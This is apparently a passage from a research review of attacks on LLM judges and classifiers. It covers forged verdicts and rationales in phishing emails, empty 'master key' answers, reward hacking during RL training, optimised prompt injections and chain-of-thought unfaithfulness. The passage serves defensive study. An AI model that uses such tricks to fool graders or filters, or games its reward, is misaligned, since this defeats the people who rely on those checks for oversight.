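A maths solution is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, which may explain why appeals had so little effect. Other experiments with fixed rules had similar results. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), emotional stories had no detectable effect on models' decisions. When the models answered in ordinary prose, their decisions shifted by −0.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4.2 to +2.8. By comparison, the paper cites effects of $h$ = 0.30–0.45 for human jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. An effect of that size would raise a 50% conviction rate to between 65% and 72%. *Judge AI* (2026) found that language models deciding legal cases ignored sympathy for a party where the law made it irrelevant, while human judges were influenced by it.

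However, a model that resists emotional appeals may still be swayed by arguments, because a criterion comment challenges how to apply the rule and a sad story doesn't. Seven of the eight models in *The Paradox of Robustness* also readily followed a one-line instruction that reversed the rule. For Jev, Li and colleagues conclude that tasks with a clear rule are safer than those that call for an overall judgment, which matches LEVER's results on MuSR.

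Even a clear rule doesn't fully protect a model. Wang and colleagues wrote 18 cases in which a simple program could compute the correct answer, and added 42 outside comments that asserted facts, reinterpreted the criterion or stated a conclusion. Jev followed 11.9% of the comments, even though no search had tuned them against it. The other models' rates ranged from 0% for the largest version of kev to 56.2% for laya, a small model that reads only 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues recommend putting explicit thresholds and definitions in the question. For example, the help desk could ask whether the printer can print now, which would leave a commenter much less to argue about.

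## Text that imitates a verdict or a line of reasoning

An attacker can write text that looks as if someone has already judged the input, rather than arguing for a wrong label and leaving the judgment to the model. A phishing email might end with a forged verdict, such as a false claim that an earlier spam check found the message safe. It might also include a forged rationale, several sentences of reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion that the sender is genuine. When a language model grades answers, whoever submits them can try handing in only the opening words of a solution.

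A reasoning classifier may treat a forged rationale as its own reasoning and build on it. The Criteria Attack's forged trace also relies on this, but the attack includes a false rule as well, so the trace's effect is hard to measure separately.

### Answers with nothing in them

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language-model judges a question, the correct reference answer and a submitted answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. The submitted answer was always one of ten strings with no content, which they call "master keys": a blank space, a punctuation mark, the word for "solution" in one of four languages, or a phrase that introduces reasoning but gives none. Because none of these strings answers the question, every acceptance is clearly a mistake.

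The table shows the share of these empty answers that each judge accepted, averaged over all ten strings and five question sets. It also shows each judge's highest share for any one string on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
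| General-Verifier (trained to compare answers) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (trained to reject empty openings) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To fix this, the researchers trained their own judge, Master-RM. They took an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 more, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution and marked as wrong. None of the ten test strings were among the additions, yet Master-RM rejected nearly all ten, and it agreed with human graders on ordinary answers as well as GPT-4o did. Judges can therefore learn to reject empty answers, and some newer ones mostly do. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open judges on 14 kinds of worthless answer, and one of the judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially only one kind.

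Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models accept a colon as the answer to a maths problem because they solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own result, ignoring the submission. They noticed Claude Sonnet 4 doing this occasionally. They found further support when they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate then fell from 88% to zero on primary-school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder maths.

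Judges solving the problem themselves and comparing their result with the reference can't fully explain why they accept empty answers. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, removing the question only lowered the acceptance rate from 62% to 50%. Llama-3-8B also accepted 82% of empty answers to problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A model that small can solve few of those problems, so its own result would rarely match the reference. Perhaps some judges, finding no submitted answer, check whether the reference looks like a sensible answer to the question. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by pairing easy problems with plausible but wrong references, which a judge that had solved the problem would reject.

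This trick is mainly a concern for people who use language models to grade work or to train other models. Spammers have little use for it, because an email with no content can't sell anything.

### How a model in training finds the trick

Zhao and colleagues discovered the flaw when a training run went wrong. They were using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge that decided which answers earned a reward. During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers consisted of the same two-word heading, and the judge marked about 90% of all its answers as correct.

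Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the model happens to write it and the judge happens to accept it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a string's exposure as the number of rewards it can expect to earn in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), $\hat{p}$ is how often the model writes the string at the start, and FPR, the false positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. A string that makes up 2% of answers and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of about 2.6.

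In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge, and each time the string with the highest exposure took over first. The string that the judge accepted most readily took over first in only 6 of those 12. In four further runs, the model's earlier training data contained two planted strings. The string that took over fooled the judge less often than the other (61–69% of the time versus 86–90%), but the model had initially written it about four to six times as often. A list of the judge's weaknesses is therefore not enough to predict which one a model will find.

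All of the exploitation happened on hard questions. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards of seven other attempts at the same question. If the honest attempts fail, an empty answer that passes earns a much higher reward than the others, so training reinforces it strongly.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant strings to get the behavior started. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, and in three control runs without planted strings, the behavior did not emerge within 300 steps. Zhao and colleagues' model developed its behavior without such help, perhaps because they started from a model without instruction training, which may be more likely to stop after a heading.

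### Rationales written for the judge

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether rewriting an AI agent's reasoning could change a judge model's verdict. It used 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites, each containing screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. The judge had to label each attempt a success or a failure, and the researchers rewrote only the reasoning. In one record, the agent had to book a hotel from 30 March but clicked on 31 March, and Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly called it a failure. When the reasoning was rewritten to claim that the site had confirmed the right date, the model called it a success, although the recorded click was still on 31 March.

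Invented progress of this kind added 20–30 percentage points to the share of failures that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accepted as successes. A more confident tone alone added 5–10 points, and a show of careful deliberation added less. The rationale's claims apparently influenced the judges more than its style did. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which interpret images better, were less affected. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase from 27 points to 18.

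Unlike the comments in LEVER, these rationales contain false statements about the case. But the judge had the evidence to refute them, so it erred by accepting a description of the evidence without checking it.

Style can affect a judge's scores more when a model has learned to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a judge that scores each step of a solution. Rewording the trained model's answers removed 43% of its gain in reward.

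*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of attacks on LLM judges, covering 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. For each task, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, which the attacker then tried to pass off as good. One attack, Fake Reasoning, inserts a ready-made rationale. On translation tasks, it was the second most effective of the eight hand-designed attacks, behind the Combined attack, which stacks several kinds of injected command. The Combined attack succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge scored a single answer and 51.1% of the time when the judge chose between the poor answer and the reference.

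Both numbers need care. For single answers, an attack counts as a success if

$$\frac{s' - s}{10} - (q' - q) > 0,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the judge's scores before and after the attack, and $q$ and $q'$ are an automatic measure of the answer's quality. Text appended to a translation usually makes it less like the reference, which lowers $q'$. A judge whose score hasn't moved at all can then count as fooled. In the paired test, an attack succeeds whenever the judge fails to pick the reference, even if it would have failed anyway. A judge that tossed a coin would score 50%.

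The success of Fake Reasoning depended heavily on the judge's instructions. With a bare template, four small open judges preferred the poor translation in 10–41% of comparisons. This fell to 0–1.7% with a template that told the judge to write its own translation first, consider listed criteria and explain its choice. When a third template dropped only the judge's own translation, three of the judges did about as well, but Mistral-7B preferred the poor translation 33% of the time. Writing its own translation first may give a weak judge something to compare with the forged rationale. If Zhao and colleagues are right, however, answering first also leads judges to accept empty answers, so an operator who adopts this template should test it against both forged rationales and empty answers.

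None of the eight defences protected the judge well without disrupting its normal grading. Breaking the text into different tokens reduced attack success the most, to 17%, but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal behaviour. Delimiters and added warnings preserved over 90% of it but stopped almost no attacks.

### Rationales found by search

An attacker can also use an algorithm to find the text. JudgeDeceiver was the first attack on judges to find its injected text by optimisation. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), which screened 863 works and reviewed 45, separates attacks that corrupt a judge during training from attacks on a trained judge. In the second group, it classes master keys as surface-level tricks and JudgeDeceiver as a prompt injection.

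JudgeDeceiver targets judges that pick the best of several answers. The attacker controls one answer, can't see the others, and so generates stand-ins for them. The algorithm then adjusts a sequence of tokens to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{position}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$$

An attacker can optimize the inserted text by minimizing a loss with three terms. The first is low when the judge is likely to write the verdict the attacker wants. The second makes the attack work wherever the answer appears in the list, and the third keeps the text natural enough to get past filters that look for gibberish. The optimization requires access to the internals of an open model, though not necessarily the one under attack.

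Al Masoud and colleagues report average success rates of 89–99% for optimised text on four open models, while the best hand-written injection reached about 40%. Text optimised on Llama-3-8B also succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. Three detection methods missed 40–100% of the attacks.

Li, Xu and colleagues had much less success with optimised attacks. Those that needed a model's internals transferred poorly and did worse than hand-written templates. This doesn't contradict the JudgeDeceiver results, because JudgeDeceiver wasn't among the 15 attacks they tested. Their Fake Reasoning attack is only a fixed template adapted from it. They also limited how long each search could run. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are old models, so results on them are a poor guide to how well such text would transfer to current ones.

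### Eight systems under the same attacks

Most of these experiments test one kind of classifier. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li and colleagues sent the same attacks to eight systems: Jev, the five LLM judges from the GPT and GLM families, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Prompt Guard 2. The systems faced up to four tasks:

- **Moderation:** flag harmful requests to a chatbot.
- **Injection detection:** decide whether the output of a software tool contains a hidden instruction.
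- **Routing:** choose between finishing the user's task and taking the attacker's action.
- **Phishing detection:** label an email phishing or legitimate.

The study used fifty attack variants in thirteen families and made 64,478 calls, usually with 100 cases per condition. Jev received each attack as its state, and the LLM judges received the same text after a prompt that restated Jev's questions. The study included Llama Guard and Prompt Guard only in tasks with a single yes/no decision.

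Commands and excuses did very little against moderation classifiers. Telling the classifier to ignore its question got nothing past any system, and the most effective excuse, claiming to be a security researcher, bypassed 6% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks. Translating the requests into Chinese got 8–14% past the six systems, with no clear difference between systems. The first run showed a large difference, but only because the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests.

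Forged verdicts did no better on moderation. The researchers wrapped requests in structured data that claimed, for instance, that a safety check had passed. None of the eight forgeries got a request past Jev, and none succeeded more than 9% of the time against the LLM judges. Two of the forgeries, including a fake system message, raised Jev's confidence that the request was a jailbreak attempt.

On phishing emails, the same idea worked:

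| Forged text added to the email | Flagged emails that Jev then passed |
|---|---|
| An administrator's approval, or a fake system message | 3–5% |
| A spam check that found legitimate mail | 10% |
| A threat level of "none" | 13% |
| A safe moderation result with a passed safety check | 19% |
| A "safe" label from an earlier moderation service | 24% |
| The last two combined | 29% |

Stating a verdict on the email worked better than claiming authority. Nesting the verdict inside several layers of data made it less effective against Jev, with a success rate of 3–5%. Such forgeries can also work without Jev's structured input. The combined version succeeded 33% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 28% against GPT-5.6 Sol, which read it as ordinary text, but only 8–11% of the time against the GLM judges.

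The largest effect came from a single sentence stating that the email was a training example and not a real attack. With it added, Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught. Random variation can't explain this result, because Llama Guard 3 had always given an unchanged email the same label in repeated runs. The sentence had no effect on Jev and changed 0–28% of the LLM judges' decisions. On the injection task, however, it raised Prompt Guard 2's detection rate from 66% to 100%, probably because that model was trained to treat remarks about the input as a sign of an attack. Specialised training can evidently make a classifier either more or less vulnerable to such a sentence, depending on what it has learned to look for.

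A simple search that added at most eight phrases from a fixed pool got 5 of 50 moderation requests past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra, though chance could explain that difference. On phishing, it succeeded on 6–7 of 50 against Jev and 13–20 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra. Most of the phrases came from attacks on LLM judges, so the comparison favours Jev. But Jev answers in 0.7 seconds, so the moderation search took about 200 seconds against Jev and 1,600 against GPT-6 Astra.

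### Are judgment-based tasks more exposed?

Li and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing rule-based tasks, such as moderation, from judgment-based ones, such as phishing detection. A forged verdict doesn't change what is being requested in a harmful prompt, but a model can mistake it for another cue when judging an email. This explanation is plausible, especially since real mail systems attach the results of earlier checks.

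The evidence is limited, though. The forged verdicts were tested on only one task of each type, and all the phishing emails came from one English-language collection. Jev had flagged only 62 of those emails, so the 29% rate represents 18 emails, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 40%. These data are enough to distinguish phishing from moderation, where the rate was zero, but not to rank Jev against the GPT judges.

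The two tasks also use different cutoffs. A harmful request passes only if the probability of every listed hazard falls below 0.35, while an email passes as soon as one probability falls below 0.5. Only 5 of the 79 moderation requests that Jev flagged were within 0.2 of the threshold for a block. If many of the flagged emails were just above 0.5, the forgery could release them even if it moved Jev's probabilities no further than it did on moderation. Comparing how far the probabilities moved on each task, for cases with similar starting probabilities, would be a much better test.

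Weak detection, rather than the type of task, may explain the larger losses on phishing. If a classifier only just recognises an email as phishing, a forgery can presumably change its verdict easily. Jev and the GPT judges caught 61–64% of phishing without an attack and lost 28–33% of those catches to the combined forgery. The GLM judges caught 77–81% and lost 8–11%, barely more than the LLM judges lost to forged verdicts on moderation, so the GLM results show little sign of a difference between the two types of task.

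But accuracy doesn't always protect a judge from manipulation. In *Gaming the Judge*, judges with similar accuracy on the original records differed widely once the researchers forged the reasoning. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard questions and found that models in training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run.

Other experiments give the task explanation some support. LEVER also did best where the question left the most room for interpretation. In Li, Xu and colleagues' paired comparisons, judges failed to pick the reference 74% of the time on code summarisation and 70% on text summarisation, but only 28–31% of the time on logic, maths and factual knowledge. These rates include mistakes the judges would have made anyway, and judges probably make more of them on summaries, so weak detection is a confound here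 too. The failure rate varied even more by judge than by task, ranging on maths alone from 7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60% for Mistral-7B.

Master keys, such as blank answers, can fool a judge model even when the task has an explicit rule. Checking whether a blank space matches the number 432 is a simple rule-based task, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted 88% of empty answers on primary-school arithmetic, compared with 51% on questions from a mix of subjects. An explicit rule protects a classifier only if the model applies it to the submitted text. Operators can use ordinary software to catch blank answers before they reach the judge.

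## Whether the written reasoning determines the label

Liu and colleagues haven't shown that "reasoning hijacking" changes the label by changing how the model reasons, although the name implies that it does. Their attack weakened when they removed the forged reasoning, but the attacker, not the victim model, had written that reasoning.

A paragraph added to a phishing email could get it through a spam filter by changing the model's reasoning, by changing the label directly, or by doing both. If it changes the label directly, the model may still write new reasoning to fit that label, but it would have given the same label without that reasoning.

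### Four combinations of email and reasoning

An experimenter can separate the two routes by mixing inputs and reasoning. Let $x$ be the original email and $x'$ the email with the added paragraph, and let $r$ and $r'$ be the reasoning the model writes for each. The experimenter pastes each piece of reasoning after each email, has the model continue, and records how often it answers HAM. This requires a model whose reasoning the experimenter can fill in, usually an open one.

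The table shows three invented sets of results, given as the share of runs that end in HAM:

| Email | Reasoning | Mostly through the reasoning | Mostly direct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($x$) | Original ($r$) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Attacked ($x'$) | Original ($r$) | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Original ($x$) | Attacked ($r'$) | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Attacked ($x'$) | Attacked ($r'$) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

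The attack adds 75 percentage points in every column. Two differences show how it does so:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(\text{HAM} \mid I, x', r) - p(\text{HAM} \mid I, x, r)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(\text{HAM} \mid I, x, r') - p(\text{HAM} \mid I, x, r)$$

When the attack works mostly through the reasoning, the direct effect is 5 points and the indirect effect is 65. The remaining 5 points appear only when the added paragraph and the altered reasoning are both present. Statisticians call this approach causal mediation analysis and average the effects over many cases.

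A large indirect effect is easy to misread. If $r'$ quotes the attacker's paragraph, pasting it after the original email reintroduces the attack. If $r'$ ends with a statement that the email is legitimate, the model may copy that verdict regardless of the argument before it. The test would also show an indirect effect if the model had settled on HAM internally before writing anything, then written a case for HAM and taken the label from it. The test identifies the text that the label depends on, but doesn't establish whether the model reached its decision before or after writing its reasons.

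### How often models mention what changed their answer

Most of the evidence comes from a simpler experiment. Researchers add a hint that favours a wrong answer, and when the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues ran this experiment in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers on hard reasoning tasks without appearing in their explanations.

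More recent models are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including a Stanford professor's supposed opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. The hints changed 10,276 answers. A judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's role in 70% of them, with rates from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on the rate.

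These rates depend heavily on the hint and on the scoring. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen's experiment and 75% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. In a third experiment, on logic puzzles, its rate was 95% for harmful hints but under 2% for helpful ones. Young's judge model classified the reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion in 54% of the relevant cases, while counting any mention of the professor gave 97%. The models evidently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often didn't present the opinion as a reason for their answer.

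Reasoning models write private reasoning before a visible answer, and it also matters which of the two a reviewer sees. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 88% of the private texts and 29% of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the shares were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 55% of affected cases mentioned the hint only in the private text and 12% mentioned it nowhere. Its figures are so close to Young's that the two may share data. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, which probably left little room for reasons in many visible answers.

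Judge models' explanations can omit much more of what influenced their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose the better of two texts with invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. Swapping the dates on two creative texts shifted Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first by 71 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned a date. GPT-4o's rate shifted by 30 points on factual answers, and its explanations didn't mention the dates either. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B cited the dates in about half of their explanations for factual answers, where a date might reasonably matter, but almost never for creative writing.

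In that experiment, the required output lists the choice before the reason. If the models kept to that order, their written reasons can't have influenced their choices, and no four-cell test is necessary.

### Moving reasoning into a clean prompt

A hint can change a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the four-cell test on such cases. They took reasoning a model wrote after seeing a hint, kept only the texts that didn't appear to mention the hint, and pasted each after its original question with the hint removed.

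When the hint was the professor's opinion, this silent reasoning made the hinted answer more likely for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct and indirect effects were often of similar size. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata tags gave the answer outright, while the indirect effect was generally larger when a pattern of black squares marked the answers. On Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning written after the metadata hint made the hinted answer *less* likely, perhaps because it contained arguments against the answer in the tags.

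The filter for reasoning that didn't mention the hint was poor. The judge model detected only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of those it reported were real. Its labels matched human labels 80% of the time. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 13% of the texts that passed the filter did mention the hint and carried it into the clean prompt. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests on texts without any of the hint's words and got the same findings, but apparently didn't repeat this one.

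In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied when a misleading hint begins to influence a model's reasoning. They chose 40 questions on which a hint giving a professor's wrong opinion made a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 noticeably more likely to give that answer. For each question, they picked one chain of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They added its first sentence to a prompt without the hint, then its first two sentences, and so on, and had the model complete the response 100 times from each point.

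The wrong answer usually became more common gradually, and no single sentence was responsible. Across the hinted runs, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. The gradual rise makes it unlikely that the model merely copied a verdict from the end of the text. But a model that had already settled on an answer might also build its case gradually, and the researchers accept that part of what they found is rationalisation. They also selected cases where the hint worked, so the result doesn't show how common such nudging is.

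Their other experiment is closer to ordinary classification. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a job applicant, and the researchers changed only the name and email on the résumé, comparing names suggesting a Black woman with names suggesting a White man. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning in such tests. Yet across eight résumés, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in its decisions, and the link was statistically significant for five of the résumés. This figure comes from a regression, not from swapping the reasoning between prompts, and it would be inflated if some of the sentences stated the decision, as they may have.

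### Editing the reasoning

Other researchers write directly into the model's reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Albert Einstein appeared over 99% of the time. They then inserted a thought about avoiding Einstein, with the reason given as either that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name or that the writer hates humans. Across 50 such lists, the expected item's frequency fell to 7–44%, depending on the model and the reason.

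When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in 1–18% of cases when it was hateful and 14–71% when it was plausible. They mostly gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover more fields. DeepSeek-R1's rate may be too low, because the researchers seem to have asked even when the item was still on the list. If none of those cases counted as disclosure, its 35% rate for plausible reasons would rise to about 63% when counting only the lists that had dropped the item.

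A spammer can't write inside the model's reasoning, and a thought that begins "I should avoid Einstein" is closer to a decision than to an argument. So this experiment shows that text inserted in the reasoning can control the output, but not that an attack on the input will produce such text.

Reasoning may still matter when editing it doesn't change the answer. Macar and colleagues tested models in a simulated office where blackmail was an option. Handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern had little effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself at that point had a much larger one. Models can also recover from edits to their reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models could keep their accuracy after someone inserted random text into their reasoning, but often wrote over 50% more to do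 so.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

An attack can also spoil the explanation and leave the answer alone. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, built a method called MATCHA to find inputs that do this. The model must give its answer first and its explanation second. For questions it gets right, the method works as follows:

1. Software inserts random tokens into the question, equal to 20% of its length.
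2. It uses the model's internal gradients to replace some of those tokens, aiming to disturb the explanation and preserve the answer.
3. A second model rejects any replacement that changes the question's meaning.
4. If the answer is still correct, GPT-3.5 judges whether the explanation is now wrong.

The second step tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}},$$

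where each term measures how far the model's token probabilities move from their original values and $\lambda$ adjusts for length. In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly answers 16, but then mistakes an inserted fragment for a fourth child with two balloons and arrives at 18.

The table averages results over two sets of maths problems and one set of commonsense questions. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

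| Model | Answer and explanation right | Answer right, explanation wrong | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 12% | 42% |
| Zephyr-7B | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 42% | 11% | 47% |

The answers weren't very robust, despite the paper's title. Every model switched from the right answer to a wrong one at least twice as often as it kept the right answer but gave a bad explanation. A second version of the method, which alters the question's numerical representation instead of its words, spoiled only the explanation in 6–15% of cases.

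Even these rates are uncertain. GPT-3.5 agreed with human graders only about 80% of the time, so grading errors could produce much of a 4–15% effect. On the multi-step maths problems, random insertions alone succeeded 10.0% of the time against Llama-3-8B, compared with 14.7% for the full method. Because the model had to answer before doing any working, it initially solved only 16% of those problems, so the 14.7% represents about 31 questions. In one example printed as a success, the model answers 15 to a problem whose answer is 12, then reasons correctly to 12, which is the reverse of what the example should illustrate.

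MATCHA shows that a model can give a correct answer followed by a faulty explanation. Because the model answers first, its explanation can't influence its answer. Jiang and colleagues chose this format for that reason, noting that in the usual order, damage to the reasoning often spreads to the answer. Their results therefore apply to judges that give a verdict and then justify it. They provide little evidence about classifiers that reason before labeling, and can't show that such classifiers also give correct labels after faulty reasoning.

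### Persuasion without written reasoning

Typed decision models write no reasoning, but the arguments in Wang and colleagues' comments still led them to make errors. Written reasoning is therefore not necessary for an argument to mislead a model, which can reweigh the evidence internally and return a different probability.

Written reasoning may still matter in a model that produces it. The same comment might affect Jev's label directly but affect an LLM judge's label mainly through the judge's reasoning. The hint experiments suggest that both effects occur in reasoning models, but that finding may not apply to these attacks, because a hint names an answer, whereas the Criteria Attack supplies a false rule and Wang and colleagues' comments supply arguments. Nobody seems to have run the four-cell test on either attack. It would be fairly easy to run on the models Liu and colleagues attacked,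 since they are open, but the experimenter would also need to report separately on reasoning that repeats the injected rule.

### Reading the explanation beside a label

A reviewer should first find out whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the label. An explanation written afterwards can still point to evidence worth checking, but it played no part in the decision. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes that a judge write notes with quoted evidence and give a score only after the notes are locked. The paper reports that this makes judges much less sensitive to irrelevant labels. Locking the notes also guarantees that they precede the verdict, though an attacker's text may already have influenced what they contain.

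The reviewer can check the explanation's claims without knowing whether they caused the label. If the explanation describes the link as leading to the bank's website and it leads elsewhere, the explanation is wrong. If the reasoning contains a rule that isn't in the operator's instruction, the reviewer has good reason to look for injected text. Both checks work best on the full private reasoning, because the visible answer leaves out much of it.

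A sensible explanation that doesn't mention the suspicious paragraph is poor evidence that the paragraph had no effect. In Young's experiment, the judge model classified the reasoning as failing to acknowledge the hint's role in 30% of the answers that hints had changed. In Macar and colleagues' examples, the bias was spread over many individually plausible sentences. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, as the example of the missing scientists showed. Sampling more explanations sometimes helps. When Zaman and Srivastava drew 16 explanations for the same question from Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor reached almost 90%, but it stayed below 50% for the two Llama models.

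When the untrusted text is separate from the case, as with comments on a support ticket, the reviewer can delete it and rerun the classifier several times. If the label changes consistently, the comments influenced it, whatever the explanation contains. The reviewer can't make the same clean comparison with a phishing email, because the attacker wrote all of it.

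## Whether more reasoning makes a classifier harder to fool

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses before it answers. A reasoning classifier uses most of it to write its reasoning, and an operator can often increase it by choosing a higher effort setting. If the label depends even partly on the reasoning, the extra text could help or harm. Suppose someone adds a false rule about generic greetings to the bank email. With more reasoning, the spam filter may check the operator's instruction and find no such rule, or it may repeat the false rule and argue from it at greater length.

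### Maths problems with a passage to ignore

The best-known evidence that more reasoning helps comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which varied how long two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent on each problem. In the main task, the operator tells the model to ignore any text between two markers. The attacker writes that text, and a maths problem follows it. The attacker wants one of three wrong answers: 42 every time, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. One attack fills the space between the markers with examples of the wrong answer. Another uses a second language model to write an attack and revise it in light of each failure, up to 25 times.

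When the attacker planted a fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Attacks on a set of unambiguous rules and injections into web pages also became less successful. The web injections tried to make the model reply with the single word "COMPROMISED", and their success rate reached zero in most settings.

In one printed example, the attacker writes a passage insisting that the answer is 42. In its reasoning, the model generates 42 as a possible answer, refers back to the instruction to ignore that passage, and calculates that 66 × 53 is 3,498. Reasoning makes this kind of check possible because the model can compare the text it was given with the operator's instructions.

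Attack success didn't always fall steadily as compute rose. When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest level of compute, worked more often as compute rose, and then worked less often as compute rose further. Zaremba and colleagues believe that a model with almost no room to reason can't carry out the extra multiplication. An operator who moves from no reasoning to only a little, to save money, could therefore end up with a model that is easier to fool.

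How far these results apply to a spam filter depends on why an attack works. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to resist an attack: it must separate instructions from data, there must be a rule about what to do, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to an unfamiliar case. They found that more compute helps with the last of these, and they make no claim about the others. They also found that it doesn't seem to help when an attack exploits a loophole or an ambiguity in the rule.

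A spam filter has trouble with the earlier items on that list because the operator can't tell it to ignore the email and no marker separates a false rule from the rest of the message. The OpenAI results are good evidence about injected commands, which an operator can tell the filter to disregard, but much weaker evidence about comments like those of Wang and colleagues, which work best when the operator's criterion is open to argument.

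### Open models on a reasoning budget

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea again on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It controlled the length of the reasoning by budget forcing. When the reasoning reaches a set number of tokens, software inserts a marker that ends it and prompts the model for a final answer. If the reasoning is about to end before that point, the software adds the word "Wait" to make it continue.

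Each test gave the model a main instruction and data containing a hidden, unrelated instruction. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to a sentence in their prompt that told the model not to follow any other instructions in the data. If they are right, longer reasoning helps by giving the model more chances to apply a rule the operator has already written, which fits the OpenAI team's list.

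However, some of the gain may come from the way reasoning was limited. A model that learned to reason for thousands of tokens may do unusually badly when software cuts it off after 100, perhaps worse than if it hadn't reasoned at all. Part of the rise from 35% would then come from a less disruptive cutoff. Comparing each budget with the model's ordinary non-reasoning mode, where it has one, would help separate this effect from the benefit of reasoning.

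### Newer judges

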